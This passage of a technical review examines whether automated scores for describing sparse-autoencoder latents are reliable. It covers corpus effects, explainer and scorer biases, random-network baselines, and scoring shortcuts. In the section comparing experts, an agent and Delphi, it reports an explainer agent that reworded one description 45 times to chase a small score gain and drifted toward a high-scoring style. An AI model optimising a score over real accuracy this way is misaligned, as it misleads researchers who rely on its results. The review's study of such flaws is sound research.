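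Other examples look more like neuron 221. On the Pile, the explainer described one Pythia latent as product descriptions and two Apertus latents as headings or titles. On GitHub code, it described all three as assembly language, a notation for a processor's basic instructions, and mentioned comments in the code each time. These three descriptions had simulation scores of 0.74, 0.82 and 0.48. Three latents from two models are unlikely to share such a specific meaning, so the theme seems to come from the corpus. Testing the descriptions on more GitHub code can't reveal this. The researchers chose these examples as illustrations, so they don't show how often the corpus affects descriptions this way.

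Specialization should matter less between the Pile and C4, which both contain general web text, but the researchers report poor ICCs there too. Average scores don't reflect this instability well. On Pythia, average detection scores ranged only from 0.66 to 0.69 across the four corpora. Paulo and colleagues likewise found median detection scores of 0.74 on RedPajama and 0.76 on the Pile, and concluded that the dataset didn't matter much. The dataset can have little effect on an SAE's overall score even if many of its latents change rank.

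The choice of corpus also determines which latents can be tested. Of the Pythia latents, 258 activated on at least one text in the sample from the Pile, but only 215 did in the sample from Wikipedia. Each sample had 10,000 texts of 32 tokens, or 320,000 tokens in total, so latents that rarely activate had little chance of appearing.

### How far the results carry over

The study drew its examples only from the 100 most activating texts and used random negatives, so it doesn't show how stable scores would be with examples from every decile or with harder negatives. It also covers only one layer of each model and one scorer. In *C²R* (2026), a study of a new way to train SAEs, scores from GPT-5-mini and GPT-5 correlated at 0.81 to 0.94. This suggests that switching between closely related scorers may matter less than changing the texts, though a correlation wouldn't show whether one scorer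 gave consistently higher scores.

The design of an SAE can still affect its scores, even though the share for architecture was small. That share may be small because the three types of SAE are too similar, and the effect wasn't always small. Detection on Apertus averaged 0.70 for one type and 0.62 for the other two, a gap of at least half a standard deviation. In the transcoder comparison by Paulo and colleagues, which also included Pythia-160M, average fuzzing scores were 74.6% for an SAE and 86.4% for a skip transcoder. They ran both through the same pipeline, with 100 texts per latent. A large difference between architectures can therefore be visible when the pipeline stays fixed, but comparing scores from two different papers is much riskier.

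All these experiments test whether a score stays the same when it should (reliability), not whether it measures interpretability at all (validity). A score computed from a latent's index number would have an ICC of 1 but contain no information about the latent. Reliability is still necessary, because an unreliable score can't be a valid measure of individual latents, even if the test looks sensible.

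### Repeating the test

Van der Ben and colleagues propose that researchers run a Stability Check before interpreting a difference in scores. Researchers repeat the evaluation several times, changing one factor, by default the random draw, and treat the scores with caution if the ICC is below 0.5 or the lift of the top list is below 2. These thresholds are conventions, and meeting both is a minimum condition. At a lift of 2, lists of the ten best latents out of 250 still share only about one latent.

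The accompanying checklist asks every paper to report:

- the name, size and subject matter of the corpus
- the number of activating examples and how the researchers selected them
- the number of independent draws
- the name and version of the explainer
- at least one measure of stability

The checklist would let readers see that two papers used different activating examples, but it has no entry for how researchers chose the negative examples. It should include one, because a few well-chosen negatives can lower a score substantially.

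Repeated draws can also improve the scores themselves. If a single draw has an ICC of $\rho$ and the errors in different draws are independent, the average of $m$ draws has an ICC of

$$\rho_m=\frac{m\rho}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

For detection on Pythia, $\rho$ is about 0.18. Averaging five draws would raise it to 0.52. Averaging ten would raise it to 0.68 and use 200 texts in total, as many as the main experiments of Paulo and colleagues. Reaching 0.75 would take 14 draws. The five draws on Pythia needed 5,970 calls to a language model and about six hours, so averaging is practical for a few hundred latents but not for millions. For simulation, the ICC across draws was about zero, so averaging wouldn't help until someone found out why the draws differed.

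## Which biases come from the language model that writes the explanation?

Averaging scores over several draws reduces noise, but it can't correct an error that the explainer makes on every draw. The standard pipeline makes some of these errors more likely, because the explainer receives only texts in which a latent fires and has to name one theme. It also writes its description in one pass, so it can't test that description against counterexamples, which people with confirmation bias also tend to neglect. People in Wason's task can at least propose new triplets, even if they mostly propose ones that fit their guess.

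### One sentence for two patterns

Suppose a latent fires on sailing words for ropes and knots, such as "halyard" and "bowline", and also on telephone extensions, such as "ext. 4021". Each pattern accounts for half of the texts in which the latent fires, but 95% of the strongest activations are on sailing words. An explainer that reads the top 40 examples sees 38 about sailing and two with extensions. It will probably leave out the extensions and write "sailing ropes and knots". If the 40 examples come from the whole range of activations, about 20 contain extensions, and the explainer, asked for a single theme, may write something broad enough to cover both patterns, such as "technical terms and codes".

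The table shows the detection scores these descriptions would get with random negatives if the scorer applied the specific descriptions literally and, when given "technical terms and codes", accepted 80% of the activating texts and 20% of the random ones.

| Description | Test texts from the whole range | Test texts from the top |
|---|---|---|
| Sailing ropes and knots | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| Technical terms and codes | 0.80 | 0.80 |
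| Sailing ropes and knots; also telephone extensions | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A score of 0.75 would look ordinary, because the median detection score for real descriptions in the study by Paulo and colleagues was 0.74. Yet the description leaves out half of what the latent does. The scorer would have given the complete description a higher score if the explainer had written it.

An explainer can also misdescribe a latent that has one clear meaning. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, searched for the latent that best separated the two classes in each of 113 labelled datasets. For a dataset about Italy, one latent separated them almost perfectly, with an area under the curve of 0.989. GPT-4o had described this latent as "names of researchers and scientific authors". Perhaps the examples it was shown included many Italian surnames in lists of authors, so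 the description fitted the texts but missed the link to Italy.

Another latent, described as "mentions of living rooms", scored 0.99 at detecting the phrase in English prompts but only 0.64 after Kantamneni and colleagues translated the prompts into French. It did not fire on the French phrase at all. *FADE* warns of a bias that could produce such descriptions. When a feature responds to a concept in English text, the explainer may describe it as representing the concept in general, but mention the language when the text is in any other language.

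### The best descriptions of 2023

Huang and colleagues looked for errors in GPT-4's highest-scoring descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons. They sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose descriptions had simulation scores of at least 0.8. For each neuron, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted the description and put each into a sentence, and the researchers checked whether the neuron fired. They also searched a large collection of text for tokens that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether those tokens fitted the description.

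One neuron, described as "days of the week", fired on a sentence about Wednesday evening and one about Philadelphia, but not on one about Thursday. Over all 300 neurons, precision was 0.64 and recall was 0.50, so half of the test sentences that activated a neuron didn't fit its description. Recall depends partly on how many sentences of each kind the researchers included. Descriptions paired with random neurons scored zero on the combined measure of precision and recall, against 0.56 for the real pairs, so most of GPT-4's descriptions captured something real about their neurons.

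Within this group, descriptions with higher simulation scores were not more accurate (the correlation was −0.1). The scores all lay between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range tends to weaken any correlation, but the scores still would not have helped anyone choose among the best neurons.

GPT-4's wording was also vague. More than 30% of its descriptions contained the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", which could mean toppings or all Italian food. A reader can stretch such a phrase to cover almost any stray activation, which makes the description hard to refute with counterexamples. Huang and colleagues removed ambiguous sentences from their tests, so vagueness can't explain the errors they counted.

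Huang and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions identified neurons that the model used. For a concept such as numbers or places, they selected groups of neurons by GPT-4's scores for descriptions of that concept, by how closely the neurons' activations followed the concept's tokens, or at random. They then applied the activation-swapping test from the year example to each group. On most tasks, the neurons selected by GPT-4's scores had about as much effect as random ones, while those selected by their activations had far more. The descriptions therefore failed to identify neurons that mattered. But they found no task on which changing a single neuron altered the answer, so individual neurons were also a poor choice of unit.

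### Bad descriptions and bad features

*FADE* tries to separate these two problems by comparing its four measures. The clarity score compares texts written from the description with random texts. If $A$ is the probability that a written text activates the feature more strongly than a random one,

$$\text{clarity}=\lvert 2A-1\rvert .$$

Responsiveness uses the same formula, but with real texts that a language model has rated as containing the concept or not.

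*FADE* reports a feature that fires on the expression "under someone's belt" but is described as "belt". Clarity is low because a model asked for texts about belts writes about literal belts. Responsiveness and purity are high, so the feature is consistent and its description needs improving. For another feature, the description captures the main concept but purity is low, and *FADE* calls the feature clearly polysemantic.

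Low purity can also come from an incomplete description, because *FADE* allows a feature to have several unrelated meanings as long as the description covers them all. The sailing latent would have low purity under the description "sailing ropes and knots" and high purity if the description also included telephone extensions. To isolate the explainer's contribution more directly, *FADE* keeps the features fixed and changes the explainer, using the latents of an SAE trained on Gemma 2 2B.

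| Average score by explainer | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purity | 0.35 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Clarity | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Responsiveness | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Faithfulness | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

Purity is 0.35 with the smallest explainer and 0.73 with the largest, so the score depends on the explainer as well as the latents. Faithfulness, which concerns the model's output, barely improves beyond the 3B explainer. A more capable explainer extracts more information from the activating texts, but those texts contain little evidence about the latent's effects.

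Training an explainer to score well can introduce another bias. The research group Transluce fine-tuned a model on descriptions with high simulation scores and used it to describe neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. *FADE* found low purity for many of these neurons despite their high simulation scores. In the top 10% by simulation score, clarity and responsiveness were only slightly better than in the full sample, and purity was worse.

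In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected three descriptions for each of 16,384 latents in Gemma 2 9B, written by Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. They scored each description by fuzzing, detection and embedding. Their software groups similar phrases from the three descriptions so that a researcher can see where the explainers agree. They treat agreement as evidence that a description is reliable, as researchers do when several people code the same interview. The analogy is imperfect because all three explainers work from activating texts and may have learned similar habits. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that explainers may share biases, so they also use the scores.

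Three interpretability researchers used the software to judge where descriptions had failed. They classified 45% to 51% of the latents as well explained. They judged another 43% to 46% to be noisy, with no coherent pattern in the examples, and found that the explainer had missed a visible pattern in only 5% to 9%. If these judgments are right, better explainers would fix only a small share of the failures.

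But each expert gave a final verdict on only about 100 latents by hand, and a classifier extended those judgements to the rest. One of the paper's authors labelled a reference set with help from Claude Opus 4.8. The experts' own labels scored 0.60 to 0.65 against it, where 1 is perfect, and the classifier's scored only 0.23 to 0.29. The labels made by hand also include more verdicts of noise (61) than of a missed pattern (20), but the imbalance is weaker. They don't come from a random sample, since the software deliberately showed the experts difficult cases.

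The scores were a poor way to find the noisy latents. A rule based only on score thresholds labeled 58% of the noisy latents in the reference set "well explained".

The study also includes a small example of an explainer's wording influencing a person. One expert read the explainers' common phrase, "missing", before the texts, found few matches and rejected the descriptions. The expert later noticed phrases such as "citation omitted" and accepted the descriptions. Kim and colleagues attribute this reversal and two others to anchoring, and report no such problem for the two experts who formed their own hypotheses first. Three participants are too few to establish this effect, but the example suggests that people who check automated descriptions should read the examples before the description.

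### When one model explains and scores

In *DECODE*, Llama wrote one of the three descriptions of each latent and scored all three. Language models that judge text may rate their own writing more highly than other models' writing, which researchers call self-preference. Kim and colleagues argue that their scores reduce this risk because the scorer classifies texts instead of rating the descriptions, but they don't test this.

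Recorded activations determine the right answers, so the scorer can't raise a description's score just by approving of it. But a model may still be better than other readers at interpreting its own descriptions. Suppose Llama writes "verbs of motion" for a latent that fires on "run" and on "decline", as in "prices declined". As the scorer, Llama may read the phrase just as loosely and correctly predict that the latent fires on both words. Another model, or a person, might predict only "run". The high score would then overstate how well the description works for readers other than Llama.

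Researchers could measure this advantage by having two models, A and B, each explain the same latents and score both sets of descriptions. If $S_{AB}$ is the average score that A's descriptions get from scorer B, the combined advantage of scoring one's own descriptions is

$$(S_{AA}-S_{BA})-(S_{AB}-S_{BB}).$$

Suppose A's descriptions get 0.80 from A and 0.76 from B, while B's get 0.77 from A and 0.78 from B. A's descriptions lead by 0.03 when A is the scorer and trail by 0.02 when B is, so the result is $0.03-(-0.02)=0.05$. Someone who used only A as the scorer might conclude that A's descriptions are better. *DECODE* has a single scorer, so its data can't show whether a description scored higher because it is better or because the scorer is biased toward it. The advantage may be small for detection and fuzzing, since Paulo and colleagues found that Llama and Claude gave similar scores to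 the same descriptions.

### Experts against the pipeline

If explainers fail because they can't test their guesses, giving them that ability should help. Parkhamchuk and Payne built an agent, a language model that can call tools over many steps, to explain 16,384 latents in Gemma 2 2B. The agent could write texts that should or shouldn't activate a latent, change one element at a time, look for counterexamples to its current hypothesis, and alter the latent's value while Gemma was generating text. One latent seemed to be about video, but the agent tried sentences about music videos and found that the latent activated on recorded evidence.

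On 27 latents, they compared the agent with Delphi, EleutherAI's software for the standard pipeline, and with interpretability researchers who wrote descriptions using Neuronpedia, their own test prompts and steering.

| Mean score (%) | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0 | 58.9 | 85.9 | 67.6 |
| Agent | 80.9 | 76.5 | 87.5 | 81.6 |
| Delphi | 85.1 | 78.8 | 87.5 | 83.8 |

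Averaged over all three tests, the experts scored 68%, the agent 82% and Delphi 84%. The post's summary gives 58% for the experts, but that is their detection score, while its figures for the other two are averages. The experts did much worse than the other two and had the best description for only one of the 27 latents. If all three sources were equally good, the experts would win one latent or none about once in 4,000 comparisons of this size. The agent and Delphi won 13 each, so 27 latents are too few to say which of those two is better.

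The experts may simply have written worse descriptions. The imaginary researcher convinced herself of "cold and ice" by typing in a few examples, and experts can make the same mistake. For one latent, the experts' description referred to grammatical words used in nonstandard ways. Parkhamchuk and Payne say it was accurate in manual testing, but it scored 30.5% on detection. Random answers should have scored near 50%, so the description led the scorer to the wrong texts. Either the description was wrong or the scorer applied "nonstandard" very differently from the experts.

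For another latent, the scorer clearly caused the experts' low score. Delphi's description, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection, while the experts' description scored 59%. The experts wrote that the latent fires on "so" or "thus" in "so far" and "thus far", and on "to" in "to date". Every text that fits Delphi's description also fits theirs, and few random texts contain either of the other phrases, so a scorer that applied both descriptions literally should have given them nearly the same score. The extra detail seems to have made the experts' description harder for the scorer to use.

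The embedding scores also suggest that the scorer favours a certain style. They don't require a language model to follow the description, and the experts trail Delphi by only 1.6 points on them, compared with 27 on detection. This support is limited because embedding scores are bad at catching precise errors.

The experts were at a disadvantage in other ways too. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote both sets of automated descriptions and scored all three sets, so self-preference could have contributed to the gap. The agent could also check its score as it worked. It had tools to find counterexamples, but these don't help much if a model is rewarded for something else. In one run, it tested four theories about a latent, then reworded its description 45 times to try to gain two more percentage points. Parkhamchuk and Payne report that it often kept refining a bad hypothesis instead of starting again, and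 that it drifted towards Delphi's style because that style scored well.

Parkhamchuk and Payne take the results as weak evidence that the quality of the latents limits how high scores can go. The agent and Delphi scored similarly, which fits this idea, but the experts scored far below any shared limit. A simple script that tried several ways of explaining each latent and kept the highest-scoring description beat both the agent and Delphi, so neither had reached the limit.

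In a separate check of 50 latents, Parkhamchuk and Payne judged that 19 of Delphi's descriptions (38%) failed. Seven were too broad or too narrow, two were wrong and three were hard to read. One of the hard-to-read descriptions used 89 words to list markers of days and times, when "temporal information in formal event announcements" would have been enough. The remaining seven described the texts that activate a latent when its effect on the output would have explained it better.

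### What the latent does next

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) studied this last kind of failure in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*. They describe a feature that fires on sentences about competition in business and finance. An explainer that reads those sentences will write something about business, but when the researchers amplify the feature, the model writes about war. The feature promotes the idea of war in contexts such as a trade war or a bidding war, which the activating texts alone don't reveal.

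The researchers tried two ways of giving the explainer evidence about the output. One multiplies the feature's direction $\mathbf{v}$, after a standard rescaling, by the matrix $W_U$ that the model uses to turn its final activations into scores for each token:

$$\mathbf{w}=W_U\,\text{LayerNorm}(\mathbf{v}).$$

The explainer then reads the tokens with the highest and lowest values in $\mathbf{w}$. This method needs no text. The other method amplifies the feature on 32 short random prompts and lists the tokens whose scores change most.

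The researchers tested whether each description fit both the inputs that activate the feature and the feature's effect on the output. In the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the description passed if the first five had a higher average activation. In the output test, the model containing the feature continued a few open-ended prompts while the researchers amplified either that feature or one of two others. A judge then chose which of the three sets of continuations matched the description, so random guessing would be right a third of the time.

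Descriptions based on activating texts generally did better on the input test, and those based on output tokens on the output test, often by 15 to 30 percentage points. Some of this follows from the design, since each method uses the kind of evidence that one of the tests measures. Descriptions combining all the evidence did better on both tests than those from any single method, except that one elaborate pipeline, which had selected its descriptions by simulation score, still led on the input test. *FADE* likewise found that descriptions based on output tokens had the highest faithfulness (0.29, against 0.21 for its own method) but the lowest clarity.

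Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 SAE latents, using descriptions that had passed both tests. The two descriptions were similar for 41% of the latents. For 23%, the output description was a more general version of the input description, and for another 23%, the two described different aspects that made sense together. The remaining 13% had no clear relation. Both methods explained these selected latents fairly well, so the disagreement may be greater among the rest.

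Descriptions that cover only the input matter most to people who want to steer a model by amplifying a latent. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, asked whether SAEs with better interpretability scores are also better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. The interpretability score was a version of detection. For steering, they amplified a latent while the model answered ordinary requests, and a judge rated the answer from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept ($C$), followed the instruction ($I$) and was fluent ($F$). The steering score was

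$$\frac{3}{\frac1C+\frac1I+\frac1F},$$

which is low if any of the three ratings is low.

Kendall's $\tau$ between the two rankings of SAEs was 0.30 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.42), where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. Ignoring ties, the SAE with the better interpretability score also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The researchers then kept only latents that strongly changed how confident the model was about its next token. Average steering scores roughly doubled, from 0.13–0.17 to 0.29–0.40, but $\tau$ fell to 0.08, which was not significantly different from zero.

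Wang and colleagues conclude that interpretability scores are an unreliable guide for choosing an SAE to steer with, and the data support this. They also suggest that interpretability is irrelevant, or even harmful, among the latents that steer best, but here they compare an interpretability score for the whole SAE with a steering score for only the selected latents. A weaker relation between the two scores is therefore unsurprising, and it doesn't show whether the selected latents were easy or hard to interpret.

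The explainer may also cause part of the gap. The judge looked for a concept taken from the latent's description, which a language model had written from activating texts. Under this procedure, the feature for business competition would get a poor steering score for making the model write about war, however reliably it did so.

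## Can a high score be reached without an interpretable feature or a correct explanation?

The flawed descriptions discussed so far mostly captured something about their latents, and those latents came from trained models. Researchers have since scored latents from untrained language models, as well as simple rules that answer the test items without reading the description or the text. Both often match or exceed the scores of trained models' latents and their descriptions.

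### Language models with random weights

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the Pythia language models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several altered versions of each. The versions differ in their weights and in their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the input.

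| Version | Weights | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Step 0 | Starting values, before any training | Starting values, before any training |
| Re-randomized, including embeddings | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained weights | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained embeddings |
| Re-randomized, excluding embeddings | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained weights | Trained |
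| Control | Trained | New random numbers each time a token appears |

The researchers drew 100 latents at random from each SAE, and Llama 3.1 70B wrote and scored the descriptions. They mainly report the area under the curve for fuzzing, the probability that the scorer rates a correctly marked text above an incorrectly marked one. A scorer that guesses at random would get 0.5.

In the largest model, the curves for the trained version and the three random versions overlap, while the control is close to 0.5. Detection gave similar results. In the smallest model, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained one, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. This may be why Bricken and colleagues, who studied a one-layer model, found that automated scores separated a trained model from a random one.

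The control rules out the simplest explanation, that the scorer gives any description a high score. In the control, a word has no consistent representation, so no latent can respond to it consistently across texts, and the scores drop sharply. The random versions keep each word's representation consistent, which seems to be enough for a high score.

The scores were also insensitive to SAE quality. Heap and colleagues trained a much smaller SAE on the 1-billion-parameter model, with only 4 latents active per token instead of 32. It reconstructed the activations clearly less accurately than the standard SAE but got similar interpretability scores.

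### Latents for single words

Heap and colleagues printed a random sample of latents from each version of the largest model. In the step-0 version, one latent in layer 12 fires on the word "trainers", whether the text is about tennis coaches, medical simulators or running shoes. In one of the re-randomized versions, a latent in layer 28 fires on the letters "lat" in "latimes", "superlativeness" and the surname "Dovlatov". A reader who saw only the marked tokens would find both latents consistent.

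To measure this, the researchers calculated how widely each latent's activation is spread over different tokens. If $p(v)$ is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token $v$ in its top-activating examples, the entropy is

$$H=-\sum_v p(v)\log_2 p(v).$$

The entropy of a latent's activation across tokens is 0 bits if the latent fires only on "trainers" and 3 bits if its activation is divided equally among eight tokens. In the trained models, the average entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In the random models, it was mostly lower and did not rise in this way.

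Plotting entropy against the fuzzing score for each latent shows a difference between the trained and random models that does not show up in the averages. In the random versions, latents that fired on many different tokens tended to score badly. The trained model also had latents that fired on many different tokens and scored well, so their descriptions captured something the tokens had in common. Entropy is only a rough measure of abstractness and is informative only together with the score, because a latent that fires on unrelated tokens also has high entropy.

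*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) also reports high detection scores for an SAE trained on a randomly initialized GPT-2. But when the researchers retrained the SAE from other random starts, the same latents did not reappear. One possible explanation is that the latents simply stand for words and each SAE learns a different selection of them, since GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and an SAE of this kind had 16,384 latents.

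### A faulty score or a real pattern?

These results may mean that the scores are faulty, because a measure of what a network has learned should be low for a network that has learned nothing. They may instead mean that the latents reflect real patterns in the text, which even a random network passes on.

Heap and colleagues show how this could happen. Suppose the input $\mathbf{x}$ is a mixture of a few active properties from a long list $\mathbf{z}$, so that $\mathbf{x}=D\mathbf{z}+\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$, where the columns of $D$ are the properties' directions and $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$ is noise. Multiplying by a random weight matrix $W$ gives

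$$W\mathbf{x}=(WD)\,\mathbf{z}+W\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}.$$

The directions have changed, but the same few properties are active, so an SAE can still be used to look for them. Real networks also have nonlinear steps. In experiments with artificial data, the researchers passed inputs through a small random network with such a step and found that the outputs were easier to rebuild from a few active components, even when the inputs were pure noise. So a random network may add sparse structure as well as preserve it. The researchers do not claim to know which effect matters more in a full language model.

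The second reading fits the evidence better. The description "the word 'trainers'" would correctly predict when that latent fires, which is what fuzzing and detection measure. A high score doesn't show that training produced the latent or that the model uses it. The random versions of Pythia can't usefully predict text, so none of their latents helps them do so.

This mistake is easy to make with text because a single token often indicates what the text is about. In the 2012 study of the face neuron, the best neuron in a network with random weights was barely better than always answering "no face", since no single pixel indicates a face.

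SAEs may still find more in trained models than in random ones, and Heap and colleagues say explicitly that they don't claim otherwise. But when a paper reports an average score for an SAE, readers need the score of an SAE trained on a random version of the same model to judge how much of the average depends on the model's training.

### Random parts in the SAE

Researchers can also keep the trained model and randomize part of the SAE. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested three versions of this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, mainly on one layer of Gemma 2 2B. They froze the decoder's directions at their random starting values in the first version and the encoder's in the second. In the third, the decoder's directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values. These SAEs scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared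 with 0.90 for fully trained ones. Scores were also close on tests of whether latents match known concepts (0.69 compared with 0.72) and whether researchers can use them to edit the model's knowledge (0.73 compared with 0.72).

These SAEs were only partly random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any chosen direction perpendicular to that starting point, because $0.8^2+0.6^2=1$. Two random directions in this layer's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the third version could learn a great deal. Even the SAEs with one half frozen could train the other half or at least adjust when each latent fires. The interpretability scores also come from a single run. Still, random directions in BERT produced themes as often as neurons did, so it is plausible that a trained model makes almost any direction look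 fairly interpretable.

*SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) later used a similar control to test its own method for detecting from SAE latents that a model has undergone supervised fine-tuning. When the researchers replaced the SAE's encoder with random directions, the effect was just as strong ($z=-16.4$, compared with $-15.9$ for the trained SAE). They concluded that the detection works but isn't evidence about the trained latents. They tried only one random set of directions.

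### Adding and removing labels

Some scoring formulas give a correct description hardly any lower a score after it is made wrong. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, ran two sanity checks on 18 formulas. They used units whose correct concept they knew, and labels marking the inputs that contain that concept. In the missing labels test, they removed a random half of the labels, as if the description had become too narrow. In the extra labels test, they added labels to random other inputs until the number of labels had doubled, as if the description had become too broad. A good formula should give a lower score in both tests.

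The extra labels test generalizes the problem of an overly broad description, such as "the word 'stop'" for a latent that fires only after "don't" or "won't". As in that example, balanced accuracy barely falls if the concept is rare. Suppose a unit fires on exactly the 0.1% of inputs that contain a concept. If the test doubles the number of inputs labeled as containing the concept, half of those labels are wrong, but balanced accuracy is still 0.9995. Intersection over union falls to 0.5.

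The researchers ran the tests on vision and language models. They rescaled every measure to run from 0 to 1, then counted how often the score fell by more than 0.001. They required such a drop more than 90% of the time on both tests, and on a theoretical version of each with ideal units.

| Share of units whose score fell | Half the labels removed | Random labels added |
|---|---|---|
| Share of top inputs that fit the description | 98.7% | 0.0% |
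| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% |
| Area under the ROC curve | 95.0% | 59.2% |
| Correlation, top-and-random sample | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| Correlation, uniform sample | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Intersection over union | 93.6% | 99.8% |

Zhou and colleagues used the measure in the first row to score their crowd workers' names for units. It never fell when labels were added, and describing a unit as "an image" gets a perfect score. Balanced accuracy and the area under the ROC curve, the usual summaries of detection and fuzzing, failed mainly on rare concepts, and most SAE latents activate rarely.

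Correlation passed when the inputs were a uniform sample but failed when half were top-activating and half random, the mixture used for most simulation scores. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that this failure explains why Huang and colleagues found so many errors in GPT-4's highest-scoring descriptions. Across units with known concepts, correlation on a uniform sample also ranked correct descriptions above incorrect ones better than the other measures did (0.88, where 1 is perfect), while correlation on the top-and-random mixture reached 0.66.

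Measures based on texts written to fit a description have the opposite weakness. They treat all other texts as lacking the concept, although some contain it. The researchers found that these measures favour descriptions that are too narrow. The clarity score in *FADE* is one such measure. A description such as "'stop' after 'don't'" could get a perfect clarity score because every text written from it activates the latent.

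The added labels were random, but a description that is too broad usually covers related things, such as all animals instead of only pets. The researchers repeated the test with real broader categories and got nearly the same results. However, a measure that passes both tests isn't necessarily good. Most of the units with known concepts also came from final layers, which may differ from hidden layers.

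The recommended measures also require many texts when applied to SAEs, because few texts in a uniform sample activate a rare latent. Researchers can add positives and correct for this when they compute the score, but they still need thousands of negatives.

### Answering from the marks alone

Even a good formula can't help if the test items reveal the answer. In the preprint *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined the fuzzing runs that Neuronpedia stores for latents of a GPT-2 SAE. Each run has 20 texts that activate the latent and five that don't, with some tokens marked in each. Chen compared the language-model scorers' stored answers with those of rules that use only how an item was built, not the explanation.

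Two steps that seem harmless separately combine to make the position of the marked tokens a clue to whether a text activates the latent. Neuronpedia cuts each activating text to 17 tokens around the latent's strongest activation, so the peak usually falls on the ninth token, in the centre. The pipeline then marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the highest in that text, which nearly always includes the central token. Texts that don't activate the latent have no activations to guide the marks, so the pipeline places them at random. But it resets the random number generator each time, so the marks land in the same places in every such text for a given latent, and almost never in the centre.

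Suppose a latent activates on words that mean going back. In one activating text, the ninth token is "return", with an activation of 10. The next word has an activation of 4, and a later one has 2. The pipeline marks the ninth and tenth tokens. In each of the five other texts, it marks, say, the second, sixth and fifteenth tokens. Someone who can't read English could sort these texts by checking whether the ninth token is marked.

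Scorers could also distinguish activating from non-activating texts by counting the marks. The pipeline marks only the more strongly active tokens in activating texts, an average of 1.9 per text. In non-activating texts, it marks as many tokens as are active in the average activating text, including weakly active ones, and rounds up, which gives an average of 3.6. Chen tested both rules on 1,001 runs covering 500 randomly chosen latents, and checked other sets of fuzzing items for similar clues.

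| Fuzzing items | Explanation-free rule: answer "yes" if | Rule's balanced accuracy | Language-model scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, GPT-2 | the centre token has a mark | 0.979 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia, GPT-2 | the number of marks differs from that in non-activating texts | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia, Gemma 2 2B | the number of marks differs from that in non-activating texts | 0.981 | 0.794 |
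| Current Delphi | the token at index 24 has no mark | 0.978 | – |

The Gemma texts are 127 tokens long and the peak can be anywhere, so the centre rule reaches only 0.552, but the number of marks still reveals the answer. That row covers just 27 runs on 12 latents. Delphi, EleutherAI's software, no longer centres its texts by default, but it marks index 24 in every text that doesn't activate the latent and in only 4.3% of those that do. Detection shows texts without marks, so none of these rules work on it.

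Neuronpedia didn't store which tokens had marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the pipeline's code, inferring which version had produced the runs. If Chen inferred the wrong version, the marks in the non-activating texts could be in other places. Chen also calculated what the centre rule would score if those marks were at random positions. With 3.6 marks among 17 tokens, the centre would have one about 21% of the time, and the rule's average score would drop to 0.880. This is still above 0.838, but the rule would beat the scorers in only 523 of the 1,001 runs, which could be chance. The result for the number of marks is more secure because it doesn't depend on their positions.

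### Top sequences first

Chen found a different clue in the data that OpenAI released with its simulation scores in 2023. For each neuron, the release lists the five sequences with the strongest activations first, followed by random ones. A rule that predicts 1 for every token in the first five sequences and 0 for all others had an average correlation of 0.227 on 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations. The rule scored higher than the simulations on 287 of the 400 neurons. Chen thought of the rule after seeing the data, which makes its score somewhat optimistic.

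The rule knows nothing about individual tokens. It does well because a simulation score combines two skills, telling strongly activating sequences from others and telling tokens apart within a sequence. Chen separates them with the identity

$$r=\sqrt{(1-\eta^2)(1-\hat\eta^2)}\;r_w+\eta\hat\eta\;r_b .$$

Here $r_w$ is the correlation within sequences, $r_b$ is the correlation between the sequences' average true and predicted activations, and $\eta^2$ and $\hat\eta^2$ are the shares of the variance in true and predicted activations that lie between sequences. A rule that gives every token in a sequence the same value has $\hat\eta=1$, so the first term is zero and the rule can't score more than $\eta$. The average $\eta$ was 0.288 on these neurons.

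GPT-4 couldn't have used the order of the list because it never saw it. Chen reports GPT-4 averages of 0.143 for $r_w$, 0.270 for $r_b$ and 0.296 for $\hat\eta$. Putting these into the identity gives about 0.13 for the first term and 0.02 for the second. These values are approximate because averages over neurons don't combine exactly, but they suggest that most of GPT-4's score came from telling tokens apart. The rule's higher score therefore shows how easy the data are, not that GPT-4 ignored the descriptions.

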